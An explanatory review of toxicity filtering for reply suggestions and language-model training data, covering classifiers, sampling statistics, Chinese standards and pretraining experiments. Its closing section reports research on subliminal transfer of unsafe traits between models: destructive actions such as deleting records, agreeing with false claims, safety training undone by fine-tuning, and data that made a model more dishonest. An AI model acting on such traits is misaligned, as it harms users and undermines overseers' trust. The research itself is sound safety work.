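Some developers use classifiers without a blocklist. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss language model whose training text covers 1,811 languages. The team trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores.

Each classifier uses an existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, to convert the document into a vector and a small network to turn the vector into a score. The training examples came mainly from a collection of documents rated for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias and violence. A document counted as toxic if its total rating was above zero, so even mild examples qualified.

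Apertus's rule removes the same share of text in each language, whatever the language's average toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold for all languages would therefore remove too much German text, a problem the quota avoids.

But the quota does not depend on how much toxic text there is. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four-fifths of what the rule removes is harmless. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay in. Removing the same share of every language is fair only if toxic text is about equally common in all of them.

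The rule also leaves a lot of text unfiltered. The team did not apply it to languages outside the nine, to code and mathematics, or to two English collections that other developers had already filtered for educational value. One of those collections supplied the general English web text for the first stage of training.

### Choosing a filter

The choice of filter depends most on whether the system selects replies from a response set or generates them. A response set is small and changes rarely, so a developer can check it with a broad blocklist, a classifier and a panel of language models together. Three models rating 30,000 replies make only 90,000 judgements. A generative system has to check each reply while the user waits. A small classifier can read the message and reply together without much delay, and a language model can then examine the few pairs with doubtful scores. A short blocklist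 of unmistakable slurs is still worth running first because it is fast and easy to update.

Volume matters mainly when filtering training text, because running even a small classifier on hundreds of millions of documents takes significant compute. That justifies the work of preparing a cascade, which is hardly worth building for a few thousand replies.

For many languages, the available tools limit the choice. Detoxify covers seven languages. Perspective covered eighteen, but Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Where no classifier works, a blocklist that native speakers have checked may be the best option. A language model may also do well, but the developer should test it in that language first.

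The cost of each kind of error determines how strict the filter should be. Suppose that showing an offensive reply does as much harm as withholding *k* acceptable ones. The system should then withhold a reply whenever its probability of being offensive exceeds

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}$$

If one offensive reply is as bad as 200 missing ones (*k* = 200), the cut-off is about 0.5%, far below the 50% or 70% that Vashishtha and colleagues used for their classifiers. The cautious cut-off in *Deep Ignorance* implies a *k* of about 94. For a response set, *k* is very large, so the developer should remove anything doubtful. The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the text being filtered. Perspective's scores were not, and a developer who uses another classifier has to check its scores against human labels first.

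## Human review and what a clean sample proves

A reply system's response set is small enough for reviewers to read every reply and approve or reject it. Training text is far too large for that, so reviewers read a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Reviewers make mistakes in both cases, and a sample can also miss problems in the text that nobody read.

### How Google built and checked its response set

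Kannan and colleagues started with the few million most frequent anonymised sentences in users' mail. At five seconds a sentence, one person would need about two years of full-time work to sort three million. The team therefore had software do most of the sorting, starting from the 100 groups that people had defined by hand, and people checked only the best matches.

The software builds a network that links each reply to the short phrases it contains, so replies that share phrases are indirectly connected. The group labels then pass from the example replies through this network to the others, a method called label propagation. Each reply *i* has a list of scores, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>*, one for each group. Minimising the paper's error function for one reply, while its neighbours' scores stay fixed, gives

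$$\hat{C}_i = \frac{s_i C_i + \mu_{pp}\, U + \mu_{np} \sum_j w_{ij}\, \hat{C}_j}{s_i + \mu_{pp} + \mu_{np} \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a person labelled the reply and 0 otherwise, *C<sub>i</sub>* is that person's label, and *U* scores all groups equally. The sum covers the reply's neighbours in the network, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of each link, and the two μ values set the balance between the terms. A reply's scores are a weighted average of its human label (if it has one), its neighbours' scores and the equal scores in *U*. After five rounds of averaging, a search for new groups among the leftover replies found up to five times as many groups as the team had defined by hand.

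Replies can share words but differ in meaning. "Thanks for nothing" shares "thanks" and "thanks for" with many friendly replies, so it could easily end up in the "thanks" group.

The raters who checked the leading replies saw each one with its group's name and a few examples. Kannan and colleagues don't report how many people rated each reply or how many replies failed.

The raters decided whether each reply belonged to its group. "Thanks hon!", the paper's example of an overfamiliar reply, clearly belongs with "thanks", so a rater who answered the question as written would approve it. Google may have removed such replies in some other way, but the paper describes no question about tone or offence. Smart Reply suggested 12,900 different replies in a day, and one person spending five seconds on each could check them all in only about 18 hours.

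### How Facebook's reviewers worked

Facebook's reviewers checked whether a reply was suitable, as Microsoft's do. *Say anything?* (Angela P. and Talia L., 2021) describes how engineers collect the most common anonymous comments and remove unclear or hostile ones, such as "i hate u". Content designers, who write the wording in Facebook's products, then remove whatever breaks a written guide, which draws on the company's rules for users' posts. The guide might allow "LOL" but not "IDGAF", which contains a swear word.

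The designers generally avoid suggestions that assume someone's race, religion, age, disability or family status. If a phrase seems risky or odd, they usually advise leaving it out.

Language managers for different regions then check the suggestions, because an emoji gesture that is harmless in one country can be offensive in another. After release, teams follow the news, user reports and employee feedback, and apply the company's updated blocklists. If many users report that a reply doesn't suit a certain kind of post, teams make the model less likely to pair the two.

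User reports are valuable because they come from people who saw the reply in context. Angela P. and Talia L. acknowledge that even a well-vetted reply can be inappropriate in the wrong context. But a report arrives only after someone has seen the bad suggestion, and many people who see one won't report it, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that the suggestions are good.

Replies that pass review can also become unsuitable later. The article's examples are "Hey guys" and "That's crazy", which once seemed harmless but may no longer be appropriate, so reviewers need to reread the whole set from time to time. The article gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether Facebook's process let through fewer bad replies than Google's.

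### The rule of three

When reviewers can read only a sample, they often find nothing wrong with it. Suppose that a share *p* of the texts is faulty and the reviewers read *n* texts chosen at random. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest fault rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

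The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the fault rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, and call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean random sample | Upper limit on the fault rate | Faulty texts this allows in 40,000 | In 1 million |
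|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 30 | 750 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number of faulty texts may be zero.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine trial results, warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a drug harmless, and advises readers to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters just as much for text, because the rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8*n), and a clean sample of 300 then allows up to 500 faulty texts in 40,000.

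The sample must also be random, because reading the 300 most popular replies reveals little about the other 39,700. A developer who finds one bad text in 300 can't delete it and call the sample clean. With one fault in the sample, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%, and deleting that text leaves any similar ones that nobody has read.

### Three hundred clean Reddit examples

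People can easily read too much into a clean sample, as happened with the multilingual Reddit dataset. Zhang and colleagues filtered it with an in-house toxicity classifier and also used Perspective API on some of the English text, which together removed about 1% of the examples. They then read 300 random examples, found nothing toxic, and concluded that their method had high recall.

Even if a sample of 300 contains no toxic examples, up to 1% of the remaining examples could still be toxic by the rule of three. In a dataset of about 59.5 million examples, that would be nearly 600,000. *A Conditional Generative Matching Model for Multi-lingual Reply Suggestion* (Deb, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same data with response sets of about 40,000 replies per language. At the same rate, each set could contain 400 toxic replies. The real number could be higher or lower, because the 300 examples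 were pairs of messages and replies, while a response set contains mostly common replies.

A clean sample also doesn't establish high recall, because recall depends on how much toxic text there was before filtering. Suppose that 0.2% of the examples were toxic and the filter caught none of them. A random sample of 300 filtered examples would still be clean about 55% of the time, since 0.998<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.55.

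More generally, suppose that the filter removes a share *q* of the examples with precision π, and that a share *t* of the remaining examples is toxic. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{q\pi}{q\pi + (1-q)\,t}$$

With *q* at 1% and *t* at its upper limit of 1%, recall could be as low as 50% even if everything the filter removed was toxic. If only half of it was toxic, recall could be as low as 34%.

To show 90% recall with the same confidence, the researchers would have needed about 2,700 clean examples if everything removed was toxic, or about 5,300 if half was. They would also have had to read some of the removed examples to measure precision, which they needed to estimate how much toxic text there was before filtering.

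The sample is even weaker evidence for the smaller languages. English makes up 82% of the dataset and Russian less than 1%. If the 300 examples followed these proportions, about 246 were in English and two or three in Russian. To show that the rate of problem examples is below 1% in each of the ten languages, reviewers would need 300 clean examples per language, or 3,000 in total.

The response sets in other languages also contain machine translations of English replies. A polite English reply can become rude in translation, for instance if the software addresses a stranger with the informal German "du". Native speakers should therefore check the translated replies, even if the English versions passed every filter. Zhang and colleagues warn developers not to use the dataset directly in a product.

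### Sample sizes and pass marks in China

China has written sample sizes and pass marks into national standards. It published three of them on 25 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They cover services that generate content for the public, so they plausibly apply to a generative reply system but not to one that selects from a response set.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for these services. Its appendix of reference methods calls for a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords that the developer updates at least weekly. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, including subversion, violence and obscenity, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so developers have a lot of freedom in choosing the rest.

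A second standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires keyword lists for each language but sets no minimum size. Its draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), included the 10,000 figure. The final text dropped it, although Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a regulatory database entry, still lists it as part of the adopted version. The final text is stricter in other ways; for example, it raised several sample sizes from 100 to 1,000.

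A minimum number of keywords is a poor measure of a list's quality, because a developer can reach 10,000 by adding alternative spellings. The tests of the filtered text are more informative. The main ones in the final standards are:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training text, checked by software | 10% of all items | 98% acceptable |
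| Fine-tuning text after filtering | 1,000 items or 10% | No known risky content |
| Personal information in training text | 4,000 items | None without consent or another legal basis |

Fine-tuning is further training of a general model for a particular purpose, such as writing replies. "Acceptable" means having none of the listed risks, which include harm to the national image as well as obscenity and discrimination, so the pass marks measure more than offensiveness.

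In the first test, a sample of 4,000 can contain 160 faulty items and still pass. A collection of a million texts with exactly 40,000 faulty ones (4%) would pass about half the time. Allowing for sampling error, 160 faults are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%, or 45,000 faulty texts. A completely clean sample of the same size would put the upper limit at 750. This pass mark is much too lenient for a response set, because a set of 40,000 replies with a 4% fault rate would contain 1,600 bad ones.

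For a collection of a million texts, the software test covers at least 100,000 and allows the software to flag 2,000 of them. This test has a different weakness. It is useful only if the developer uses different tools from those that did the filtering, because the same keywords and classifier will flag almost nothing after the filter has removed everything they can detect.

The rules for fine-tuning text are stricter. If the assessors recognise every fault, a clean sample of 1,000 texts gives an estimated upper limit of about 3,000 faulty texts in a million.

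Both standards require the consent of the person concerned, or another legal basis, to use personal information, and consent to use sensitive details must be separate. Users must also be able to stop a service from training on what they type, in no more than about four clicks. These rules are hard to apply to email. If Will writes to a friend about Maria's illness, he can consent to the use of his message, but the information is about Maria, who may not know the message exists. The training-data standard also recommends removing identifiers, but an assessor can pass a developer who hasn't done so.

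The standards may be less strict in practice than they are as written. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write in a note on the services standard that it is unclear how enforceable the tougher measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree about what is offensive. The volunteers in Vashishtha and colleagues' study chose the same severity level only 44% of the time, and Chance and colleagues found little agreement about slurs even within the groups the slurs target. A developer therefore needs a rule for combining several opinions.

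The third Chinese standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers people who write and label examples for training models. One person labels an example and another reviews it. If several people label the same example differently, an arbitrator chooses the final label and keeps a record. When more than 5% of the examples meant to teach a model safe behaviour fail review, the developer must discard the whole batch.

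Arbitration takes time, and a response set rarely needs it, because the developer can simply drop a disputed reply. Suppose that 400 of 40,000 candidate replies are bad, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the bad replies and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Bad replies missed | Good replies removed |
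|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80 | 1,980 |
| Remove if any of three objects | 3 | 5,648 |
| Remove if at least two of three object | 42 | 287 |
| Remove only if all three object | 195 | 5 |

For a response set, the best rule is to remove a reply if any reviewer objects, since about 34,000 good replies remain. A majority vote makes more sense when reviewers are labelling examples to train a classifier. Removing every example that a reviewer objected to would take out the borderline cases, and labelling them all offensive would teach the classifier to flag too much.

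The developer should keep the individual votes as well as the result. If reviewers from one region reject a reply that everyone else accepts, the reply may be offensive only there, and the developer can remove it for that region alone.

### What all the reviewers miss

The table's figures are correct only if reviewers make independent mistakes, but people with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 40 of the 400 bad replies use slang that none of the three reviewers knows. All three will approve those replies, so the strictest rule misses about 43 bad replies, not 3. A fourth reviewer with the same background would barely help, but one who knows the slang could catch most of the 40.

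This is a good reason for Facebook's review by region, and for including reviewers of different ages, religions and ethnic groups. Even then, they will miss expressions that are new or known only to a small group.

Developers can measure some of these mistakes by mixing known bad replies into the reviewers' work. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted replies, their recall is about 80%, which developers can use to adjust the rule of three. Planted replies also show whether reviewers stay attentive after approving hundreds of harmless ones. However, developers can plant only the kinds of offence they have thought of, so the test doesn't measure how well reviewers catch unfamiliar slang.

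Some replies are offensive only in context. Reviewers would be more likely to spot them if they saw each reply paired with several messages, such as news of a promotion, a complaint and news of a death. This multiplies the work, but a developer could limit it to replies that express strong emotion or a flat refusal.

### The privacy cost of reading

Reviewing a response set reveals little about individual users if reviewers see only sentences that many people wrote. Reading a random sample of mail reveals more, because most of the messages are unique. Reviewers may learn about the illnesses, debts and quarrels of people who never agreed to it, and may even recognise someone.

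A stronger guarantee requires reading more messages. To show that fewer than one message in 10,000 contains a phone number, reviewers have to read about 30,000 messages without finding one. Reviewers also see any private details the scrubber missed. If it left identifiers in 1% of messages, reviewers who check a sample of 4,000 will see about 40 messages that contain them. China's test for personal information has the same drawback, because someone has to look for private details to confirm that there are none.

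Developers can limit the harm by controlling access to shared workrooms, keeping detailed activity logs, and revoking access when someone leaves, as the annotation standard requires. These measures make messages harder to copy or leak, but reviewers still read them.

Another option is to ask some users to donate their mail for testing. But their correspondents haven't agreed to this, and people who volunteer may write about less private matters than those who refuse. A clean sample of donated mail therefore doesn't reliably show how much personal information the filter misses in other users' mail.

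Software can also search the mail inside a protected system and report only totals, but the totals leave out whatever the software misses. A developer who trains a generative system on private mail without letting anyone read the mail can't use the rule of three to show that it is clean.

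## How filtering the training text changes a generative model

A generative model could assemble insults from ordinary words even if its training text contained no abuse. Filtering therefore only makes offensive replies less likely, and experiments since 2021 have measured the size of this reduction and the drawbacks of filtering.

### How a model writes what it never read

At each step, a generative model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Deleting every "leave me alone" from the training text may make "alone" less likely after "leave me", but not impossible. Many tokens are parts of words, so the model can also generate a word that never appeared in its training text.

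Models can generalise from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which quoted French, and that the model learned basic French. A filter is likely to leave similarly small amounts of abuse in the training text, such as insults in a novel's dialogue.

Offensive language can also come from the user's message. The model can copy a slur from it, and a hostile message makes hostile words more likely in the reply.

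### Comparisons from 2021 to 2023

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, so even the standard version learned from blocklist-filtered text. For the other versions, they also removed documents that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

Each model generated 25 short continuations of each of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, as well as text with no opening. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

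| Filter | Documents kept | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Perspective, 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Perspective, 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Perspective, 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Blocklist and output filter | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Perspective, 0.05, and output filter | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

A prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic, so the share of individual continuations that were toxic was much lower. The results also depend heavily on the input, as the last column shows. Even the model trained after filtering removed 78% of the documents often continued a toxic opening with something toxic.

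With the output filter, the model generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier selected an acceptable one. This reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter did and required no retraining, but generating extra continuations takes time.

Perspective was used both to select the training text and to score most of the results, which favours the filtered models. Human raters agreed that filtering helped, but they found that most continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75 were not toxic after the strongest measures were applied. Among the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

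The strictest filter also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. It did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing a passage's last word fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its sentences were still about as grammatical and easy to understand as before.

A blocklist had a smaller effect in an experiment at the AI company Cohere. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues compared models with 355 million parameters in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). Maximum toxicity, scored by Perspective, was 0.93 for the model trained on unfiltered text and 0.88 for the one trained on blocklist-filtered text.

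For another model, the researchers added a filter that can detect hostility that uses no blocklisted words. They wrote hateful "trigger phrases" and had a larger language model calculate how likely each phrase was to follow the start of each document. Removing the documents where a phrase was unusually likely cut maximum toxicity to 0.78. But when people reviewed a sample of the documents the filter flagged for removal, they judged 83% harmless and only 9% harmful.

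The blocklist reduced accuracy on the last-word test from 68.0% to 62.2%, but the model trained with both filters scored 67.5%. This is odd, because that model's training text was a subset of the text that passed the blocklist. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested Shutterstock's list itself. They started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the blocklist and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the text. "Recognising toxicity" means classifying toxic text after further training on labelled examples.

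| Filter | Text kept | Writing toxic text | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering with the list reduced toxic output by about a quarter. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduced it nearly as much while removing a third less text, although Perspective was again also used to score the output. After toxic prompts, the list lowered the toxicity score only from 84.6 to 74.7 out of 100, even though no training document contained a listed word.

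Stricter filtering made the models worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the answers.

### Who loses most, and whether scale helps

Welbl and colleagues' standard model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but their filtered models predicted text about women less well than text about men. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, which the standard model already predicted better. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage from other detoxification methods and warns that it pushes people to change how they write or hide who they are. In a reply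 system, people who write in African American English would get worse suggestions.

Larger training budgets may change which text is useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on raw web text with training on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text after many passes through it. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order. The filters removed foreign-language, repetitive or low-quality pages, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how toxic their output was. The result suggests that deleting harmless text by mistake can still hurt models in very large training runs, but it doesn't show that abusive text is safe to keep.

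### The case for prevention

After pretraining, the first stage of training, most developers train a model further so that it is polite and refuses harmful requests. Researchers disagree about how much this later training can correct what the model learned in pretraining.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that safety training given after pretraining only hides what a model has already learned. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them all the same safety training, and then trained them on ordinary maths problems. Before the maths training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Afterwards, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of them, while the best of the models pretrained for safety complied with about 8%. A developer who trains a polite general-purpose model to write email replies could undo its safety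 training in the same way.

But deletion was not what made the best model safer. The researchers scored documents from 0 (safest) to 5 and changed the training text step by step:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents, plus rewritten versions of those scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
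| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen such requests and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. They reduced compliance from 20% to about 8% by inserting a warning marker throughout unsafe passages in the training text, then having the software drop the continuations most likely to lead to that marker while the model was writing. This method requires unsafe text in the training data, so the experiment supports changing the training text but not simply deleting the bad parts.

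Rewriting toxic text before training has drawbacks too. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that stronger settings of its rewriting method make the text more formulaic and can remove sarcasm and emotion. Suggested replies are often bland already, and training on text rewritten this way could make them blander.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that including some toxic text in the pretraining data makes a model easier to steer away from toxicity later. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total.

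The models were then steered as they wrote. A simple classifier found the directions in a model's internal activations that best separated toxic from harmless text, and software pushed the activations away from the toxic side. The table shows Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen. The prediction error in brackets measures the damage to general ability.

| Training text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
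|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 28.3 (2.72) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 8.2 (2.85) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model, but even weak steering made it much less toxic than the other, with almost no downside.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so the concepts overlap. They measure the overlap of concept *i* with the others as

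$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a vector of length 1 that represents a concept's direction. If toxicity overlaps heavily with a harmless concept, pushing the model away from one also damages the other. In a toy model, a rare concept overlapped less with the others as the number of training examples for it increased.

Direct preference optimisation, a common kind of later training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on models that had been trained on some 4chan text. Afterwards, the toxicity score was 38.9 without 4chan text and 27.5 with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary training on good examples, the scores were close, at 39.3 and 37.6.

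The 4chan model's advantage depends on the test. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one do about equal damage to general ability. With those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit also peaked at about 10% 4chan data, and Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and datasets.

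### How far the two sides disagree

Maini and colleagues counted how many harmful requests a model answered, while Li and colleagues scored the toxicity of the text a model generated. Both found that a model can benefit from learning about unsafe text. They differ mainly on whether developers should rewrite and label that text during pretraining or leave it as it is and rely on controlling the model later.

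Relying on later control, such as steering, is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers and can keep the control switched on. It is riskier if other people can download the model or train it further, since a model trained on more abuse is more toxic once the control fails. Later training can also make filtering less important. Tice and colleagues trained models on extra examples of well-behaved AI and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after later training. Their filter removed text about AI, though, so the gap might not close the same way for abuse.

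Expert summaries have become more favourable to changing the training text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that harmful text in pretraining sometimes improves safety and sometimes reduces it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) said that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards. It cites Maini and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, and *Deep Ignorance*. None of these shows that deleting abusive text from the training data is enough to stop a model from writing it.

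Developers can combine filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before training, then training a separate copy of the model for safety and using that copy to teach the final model.

### Hiding single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested a finer method than removing whole documents, in which a classifier labels every token and the model learns only from the acceptable ones. Training normally reduces the model's error on every token. With this method, the error is

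$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is 0 if the classifier flagged token *x<sub>i</sub>* and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context but doesn't learn to write them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

One study used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When placeholders replaced the medical content in the training text, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology and none in more distant subjects.

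Token filtering also made the model easier to control. All three models were then trained to refuse health questions. The model trained on text with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered text, and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

These results may not apply to abusive text. Rathi and Radford suggest that their model learned to refuse anything that contained unfamiliar tokens. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar tokens, so a model can't recognise it that way. *Deep Ignorance* also distinguishes scientific knowledge, which filtering can suppress, from toxicity, which filtering does not reliably prevent.

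An insult such as "We got more done before you joined" has no single offensive token, so the classifier would have to flag the whole sentence, which is little different from deleting it. Token filtering looks more useful for a long page that is harmless except for one slur, because the model could still learn from the rest of the page.

### Training on replies that another model wrote

To avoid using private mail, a developer can have a large language model (the teacher) write sample replies, then train a smaller model (the student) on them. Sample replies that pass every filter can still cause unwanted behavior in the student.

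Word lists remove most explicit references to a habit. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used a list of 238 words to screen training text for references to animals, which rejected 13.5% of documents. A language model then found references to the target animal in only 0.29% of the continuations that passed.

A trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model trained on its output, even if the text never mentions the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased text on unrelated subjects, and training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference by 19.1 percentage points. The increase was still 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. The paraphrases had passed keyword checks and strict checks that their meaning matched the original.

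A second filter may not help. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested whether student models would pick up a teacher model's tendency to choose destructive actions, such as deleting records. After a keyword filter, a language model checked the 1,200 training examples and removed one. The average transfer was 35.5% before this check and 41.8% after it. The rise means little because results varied so much between training runs, but there was no sign of a benefit.

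Hiding particular words from training can also fail when a student model learns to copy a teacher model's word probabilities. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) gave teachers a preference for particular commercial names and never rewarded the students for writing those names. A student's probability of writing the preferred name still rose to 40% on average, because the students copied the teachers' probabilities for other words, including words that the model represents similarly. The result doesn't show that a student would learn to swear from an ordinary teacher's polite replies.

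The evidence for subliminal learning comes mainly from teachers and students built on the same model, and results for different models are mixed. Traits that appear only under certain conditions also transfer less predictably. In the study of destructive actions, students did not inherit a behavior that depended on a trigger phrase, but the student models in Madl's study acquired about 63% of a teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. This tendency would be worrying in a reply system, because agreeing with a message can itself be offensive.

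People also cannot reliably spot such problems by reading the examples. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 small sets of training examples that look ordinary but cause unwanted behaviour, such as recommending self-harm. In 63% of trials on a selection of these sets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86% of trials.

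Ye and colleagues searched for surprising cases, so their collection doesn't show how common such data is. But they also mention a real case in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills accidentally made it more dishonest. A developer who trains on model-written replies should therefore test the teacher model for unwanted habits before using it, then test the student model's replies to insults, bad news and false claims.
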